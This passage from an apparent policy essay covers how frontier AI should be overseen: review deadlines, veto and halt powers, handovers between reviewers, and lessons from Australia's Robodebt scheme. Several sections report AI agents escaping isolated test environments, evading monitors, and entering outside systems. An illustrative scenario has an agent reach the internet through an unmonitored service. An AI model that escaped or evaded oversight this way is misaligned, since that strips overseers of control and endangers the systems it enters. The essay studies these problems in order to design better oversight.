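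Khan's extension would help if many submissions arrived in the same month, but not if CAISI were permanently short of staff. In this example, the backlog would use up a one-month extension in about two months, and developers would again release models that nobody had reviewed. CAISI would need 50% more capacity to review everything. Khan notes that a House draft implies a budget of about $100 million a year, and thinks a shortage of experts and secure facilities would limit CAISI more than a shortage of computing power.

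Release by default also gives developers a reason to overload the reviewer. They could submit several minor versions at once or send their documents late. The review period should therefore start only once CAISI has all the documents, and reviews of minor versions should not use up the time it needs for major ones.

The US Food and Drug Administration uses both defaults. A company can usually begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the agency objects, but it cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it. An AI law could let a developer give a model to a few hundred monitored users if CAISI ran out of time, but require approval before the developer released it to millions. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, even the small release should require approval.

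Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two figures for each new generation of models: the time it took to build and the time an independent team took to check it. Developers would also state in advance which checks they had to finish before the next major step. If building kept getting faster and checking did not, everyone could see from the figures that a backlog of checks was coming. The figures would not show whether a model was safe, since the speed of a review does not determine its quality.

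### Stopping training and internal use

A deadline before public release does not help if the harm occurs during training or internal use, as it did in July 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give their outside supervisor a veto over starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting agents operate outside an isolated test environment.

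The third veto is meant to cover cases like the Hugging Face attack, but as written it might have missed that one, because the agents got out on their own, without anyone at OpenAI deciding to let them out. Events such as the discovery of an agent on a network it was not supposed to reach should therefore also trigger a stop.

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would require developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before their models could pass each of a series of capability thresholds. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI thinks the first check should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Such checks could stop a dangerous model before anyone used it. But if developers measured their own progress, an outsider would have to check the measurements.

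Training may have to stop within minutes. When OpenAI replayed the July attack through its newer monitors, the monitors raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. In a real incident in September, the monitors flagged a model's escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Both accounts come from OpenAI.

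No outside panel could meet that quickly. The people on duty need the authority to halt a run without asking a manager whose project would fall behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it. A rule that suspicious activity stops an evaluation would have spared OpenAI's responders from having to decide on 27 June whether stopping was "required".

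Outsiders could be much more useful in deciding when to restart. When OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, agents had a new message board within a day. A reviewer who had to approve that restart could have asked someone to test the rebuilt service first.

In September, OpenAI again reserved this decision for itself, saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). An outside body would need a more specific test, such as whether a separate team fails to get an agent online in two days of trying.

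To stop a deployment, the developer would also need to halt other copies of the model with the same access, cancel any passwords they had found, and warn the companies whose systems they had entered. It should save the logs before repairing anything, because repairs can erase records, as OpenAI's rebuild did with the agents' messages. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other instruments on AI and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when to restart.

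Pausing a training run is usually safe because developers regularly save copies of the model and can resume from one. Switching off an agent in use can be more dangerous. If a coding agent is halfway through updating a hospital's records, stopping it instantly could leave nurses unable to open them. Before the agent starts work, the developer and the hospital should agree on a safe sequence of steps for shutting it down, and rehearse it.

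## How layers of review support or fail one another

A regulator can stop a dangerous agent only if it learns about the danger in time, and that warning will often come from another reviewer. Each reviewer also has to contribute something the others lack.

A second layer of review can add different evidence, as when Ofsted's inspectors look at a council's casework themselves instead of relying on the council's reports to an improvement board. It can also add different incentives. Federal bank supervisors, for example, seemed less worried than state supervisors about the local economy. Or it can have power over the first layer, like a parliamentary committee that makes a regulator explain in public why it did nothing.

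A layer of review that provides none of these just creates more work. The outside auditor under the White House Accord could become such a layer. The company pays the auditor, and if the auditor also relies on the internal team's records, it will probably reach the same conclusions as that team a few weeks later.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose three reviewers each catch 60% of the flaws visible in their evidence, and their mistakes are independent of one another. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of those flaws.

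Now suppose all three reviewers get their evidence from the developer, and 20% of flaws never appear in it. The reviewers miss all of those, plus 6.4% of the other 80%, which is about 5% of all flaws. Altogether they miss about 25%.

A fourth reviewer who used the same evidence would only reduce the share of flaws missed to 22%. But if one of the original three collected evidence that showed every kind of flaw, and still caught 60% of them, the share would fall to 13% without adding a reviewer. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what share of flaws a developer's records leave out.

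Reviewers can also share a blind spot because they think alike. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that developers' own testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who look for failures they can imagine from their own experience. A security researcher may recognise manipulation in a message that a child would take for friendly conversation. An outside team of similar people would have the same difficulty. If 20% of flaws were hidden from all three reviewers on a team, and all three missed the same 40% of the rest, together they would miss 52% of all flaws, as many as one of them would miss alone.

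### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system for recovering supposed welfare overpayments, ran for more than four years despite coming before an ombudsman, a tribunal and Senate committees. The Department of Human Services took a person's yearly earnings from tax records, divided them by 26, and treated the result as their income for every fortnight of the year. If that figure was higher than the earnings the person had reported while on benefits, they had to disprove it or face a debt.

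Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits for the other half, and correctly reported that she was earning nothing. The system would have counted her as having $1,000 a fortnight in undeclared income while she was on benefits.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later traced how this happened. The Attorney-General's Department summarised its findings in a document released as the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *FOI 2024 026*. According to that summary, an internal departmental analysis in 2014 showed that averaging and manual calculation produced different debts in just over 95% of cases. The same year, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation.

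Between 2016 and 2019 the robodebt scheme recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. After repayments and other costs, the government lost about $565 million. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide.

#### The Ombudsman

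The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, began an inquiry in early 2017. The office could ask for documents and publish recommendations, but it could not order the department to stop.

At a meeting on 16 January, officials from Social Services did not mention the 2014 legal advice. When the Ombudsman's office asked in February about the legal basis for averaging, the officials sent only a new, favourable opinion. The Royal Commission later found that this opinion was wrong and that its author had written it under pressure.

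The Ombudsman's office might never have learned of the earlier advice if Human Services had not separately sent it a 2015 briefing that referred to a need for new legislation. The office asked Social Services to explain. On 1 March the officials sent both legal opinions and falsely claimed that Human Services had changed its plans to deal with the earlier concerns.

The Ombudsman's office now had two conflicting opinions and could have asked an independent lawyer which was right. Instead, its April report left out the text the office had drafted on legality and included a letter from the head of Social Services assuring readers that the scheme was lawful. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the Royal Commission concluded that the report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy" and that the investigation "did more harm than good".

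Human Services had paused the system that January and resumed it after the Ombudsman's report. Ministers and officials then cited the report whenever critics questioned the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the Ombudsman as having found the scheme lawful, but the Royal Commission thought the report had avoided that question. Ministers presumably found it easy to read the report as a clearance, since a watchdog read it that way nine years later.

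The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and classed this as corrupt conduct. The deception explains much of the failure, but probably not all of it, because the Ombudsman had the conflicting opinions before the report came out.

A follow-up inquiry had a similar result. The Ombudsman's draft of February 2019 included a section on legality. The new head of Human Services replied that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that comments on it might affect a court case. The Ombudsman then removed the section. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised the department head that the woman suing the department had good prospects, but the department head did not correct what she had told the Ombudsman.

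#### The tribunal and the Senate

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, understood the problem much better. It saw individual debts and the evidence for them. On 8 March 2017 it ruled averaging unlawful because the method did not provide enough evidence that a person owed anything.

But the tribunal could only set aside the debt in front of it. The department did not appeal, and it kept averaging other people's incomes. An appeal would have taken the case to the tribunal's second tier and made it public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. By accepting the loss, the department therefore avoided publicity.

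The tribunal's ruling came two days before the Ombudsman's office sent out its draft report and a month before the final version, and it answered the question that the final report left open. If the tribunal had been required to send such rulings to the Ombudsman, leaving the question open would have been much harder to defend.

Terry Carney, who had decided one of the later cases, published an article about the scheme's legality in April 2018. The article helped prompt officials at Social Services to ask an outside law firm for advice. The firm sent a draft that August, and the officials left it as a draft for more than a year. The Royal Commission later recommended that officials finalise such advice within three months or record why they had not.

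Senators heard directly from people who had received demands, and in 2017 they recommended a pause, but they could not force one on a government that was counting on billions of dollars in savings. A later Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice* (Parliament of Australia, 2022), called for a royal commission and included a section on the deliberate withholding of information. Averaging had ended more than two years earlier, and government senators still dissented. Parliamentary privilege, which protects what people tell Parliament, also limited how the Royal Commission could use evidence from an earlier Senate inquiry.

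#### What stopped it

Two lawsuits ended the averaging. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019 and Deanna Amato in June. The government tried to avoid a ruling in either case, and recalculated Masterton's debt within five days of her application. But the lawsuits forced its lawyers to work out whether it could win.

In March they recommended asking the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. Officials took five months to send him the question. He advised on 24 September that averaging did not comply with the law, and in October another lawyer told the department that it had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averages alone. Eight days later, it agreed to a Federal Court order that averaging could not establish Amato's debt.

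The department had misled the Ombudsman's office, declined to appeal the tribunal's ruling and carried on despite the senators' recommendation. It had none of these options with a court that was about to issue a binding, public decision.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agency heads have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman's office keep a log of its communications with agencies and have stronger powers to obtain information. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier rulings. These are good changes because they would help each reviewer see more and learn more from the others, but the Ombudsman would still have no power to stop a scheme.

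### One agent, five reviewers

Frontier AI could have similar gaps unless someone decides in advance who passes what information to whom. Suppose a regulator can order a short halt, and embedded evaluators find on a Monday that a developer's coding agent has been reaching the internet through an unmonitored service. The deadlines below are illustrative.

| Handover | What triggers it | What they pass on | Deadline |
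|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators to regulator | An agent gets around a restriction without a monitor noticing | The finding, the logs behind it, and a list of what the evaluators could not examine | 24 hours |
| Regulator to partnership | The agent has entered an outside system, or other developers may have the same flaw | The route the agent took and signs of a break-in, without trade secrets | The same day |
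| Regulator to improvement board | Repairs will take more than a month | Each finding, the repair it needs and the evidence that would prove the repair works | 30 days after the first finding |
| Improvement board to regulator | A repair is two weeks late, or staff take over an hour to catch a staged escape | The failed item and the developer's explanation | Two working days |
| Regulator to legislative committee | The regulator decides not to act on a warning from the board | The warning and written reasons, with secrets in a confidential annex | Five working days |

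The evaluators tell the developer immediately and the regulator by Tuesday. The developer must send its own account by Thursday, so the regulator can compare the two. This duplication is worthwhile because the Ombudsman's office learned what Social Services was holding back by getting documents from a second department.

On Tuesday the regulator halts the agent for three days and sends in inspectors. On Wednesday the inspectors find that the agent also entered a software supplier's server, and the regulator tells the partnership that afternoon. The partnership's members warn the supplier and ask other developers whether their agents use the same service. By Friday they report back that two developers said yes. The regulator then asks an independent panel to extend the halt until the developer has blocked the service and a separate team has tried and failed to get the agent online.

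Blocking the service takes a week, but putting a monitor on every run will take months. The regulator lets the agent restart under closer supervision and sets up an improvement board to track the remaining work. In the fourth month, staff take three hours to notice a staged escape. The board cannot order another halt, so it sends the result to the regulator, which has five working days to restrict the agent or explain to the committee why it has not. The committee cannot switch the agent off either, but it can question the regulator's head in public within a month.

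Two rules would make findings less likely to be lost or changed as they pass from one body to the next. Recipients should be able to add comments to a finding but not alter or delete its original wording. And if a recipient misses a deadline, the finding should go to the next body automatically. Without the second rule, someone could withhold a warning by leaving it in draft, as officials did with a law firm's advice on Robodebt.

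Williams and Scurrell propose a simpler version in which outside evaluators send findings to the company, its regulator and national cybersecurity bodies. Severity, rather than the number of incidents, would determine when a finding is escalated. They set no deadlines, and nobody has tested the proposal.

A severity rule works well for a break-in, but it could miss a series of small evasions like those OpenAI's staff noticed in late May 2026. Williams and Scurrell separately want regulators to add up minor reports, which would help catch such a series. For the coding agent, a third evasion by the same route within a month could trigger a report even if each one had looked harmless on its own.

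### What layers cost

Five reviewers may ask for the same logs in five different formats, and the engineers who answer them are often the ones who should be fixing the monitors. A shared archive would save much of that work, but reviewers who used only the archive would all miss whatever the developer had left out of it. Reviewers should share routine records, and each should also have its own source of evidence, such as private interviews or unannounced tests.

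Layers of review also tend to accumulate. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that successive requirements for records, reasons and disclosure made individual American government decisions easier to review but made the whole system harder to understand. He says they also led to delay, expense and defensive paperwork. In one example, the government took three years to change one number in an air pollution standard and had to process 700,000 comments. Some of that time may have improved the decision, and the example concerns public agencies rather than AI developers. But a developer facing five reviewers might well start writing documents to protect itself rather than to inform them.

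Adding reviewers can also diffuse responsibility. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 60% of flaws and misses 40%. If a second reviewer joins and each relaxes because the other is there, so that each catches only 35%, together they miss 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%, slightly more than the first reviewer missed alone. The effect was stronger in Robodebt, where the Ombudsman's report gave people a reason not to look again. A minister who took office in December 2017 told the Royal Commission that he had relied on it. One named person should have to act on each finding, as in a statutory partnership.

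Every extra reviewer is also another possible source of leaks. If each of five bodies had a 2% chance of leaking a developer's secrets in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10%. But most handovers do not require sharing those secrets. The partnership needs to know how the agent got out, but it does not need the model or the developer's research plans.

Delay is potentially the most dangerous drawback of layered review. If five reviewers each took ten working days, one after another, a decision would take ten weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents needed about a day to set up a new message board. The regulator should therefore be able to halt an agent without consulting the other layers, which could then review the case in parallel while the agent is off.

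### One strong regulator

All these drawbacks are arguments for replacing the layers with one strong regulator. The developer would answer one set of requests, fewer people would hold its secrets, and nobody could blame another body for a missed warning. A single regulator could also hire most of the few people who can assess a frontier model, instead of competing for them with four other organisations.

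Robodebt supports this view to some extent. Several bodies reviewed the scheme but could not stop it, and it ended when it was challenged in a court with the power to do so. A regulator able to read both legal opinions, consult its own lawyer and suspend the scheme could have ended it in 2017.

A single regulator might not use its power. The Federal Aviation Administration was slow to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, and it might have waited even longer if regulators in China and Europe had not acted first.

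An American regulator would also depend heavily on the president. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a roughly 90-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal, as Caputo explains. The ruling makes it clearer who is responsible for an agency's decisions, but a president who wanted faster AI development could now replace an AI regulator's head for repeatedly halting deployments. The president could not dismiss the members of a legislative committee or the head of a foreign regulator.

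The earlier arithmetic gives each side some support. A single regulator that catches 80% of visible flaws but gets all its evidence from the developer misses 36% of all flaws, while the three weaker reviewers miss 25% with the same evidence. But a regulator that collects its own evidence and catches 80% of all flaws misses only 20%, fewer than the three reviewers combined.

Governments should probably begin with one regulator that has its own evidence and the power to halt an agent, and then add only layers that make up for its weaknesses. Embedded evaluators would see things that visiting inspectors miss. A legislative committee could ask why the regulator had not acted. A partnership is useful when several organisations each hold part of the evidence. An improvement board is useful when repairs will take months, but not when a developer can block a faulty service in a week.
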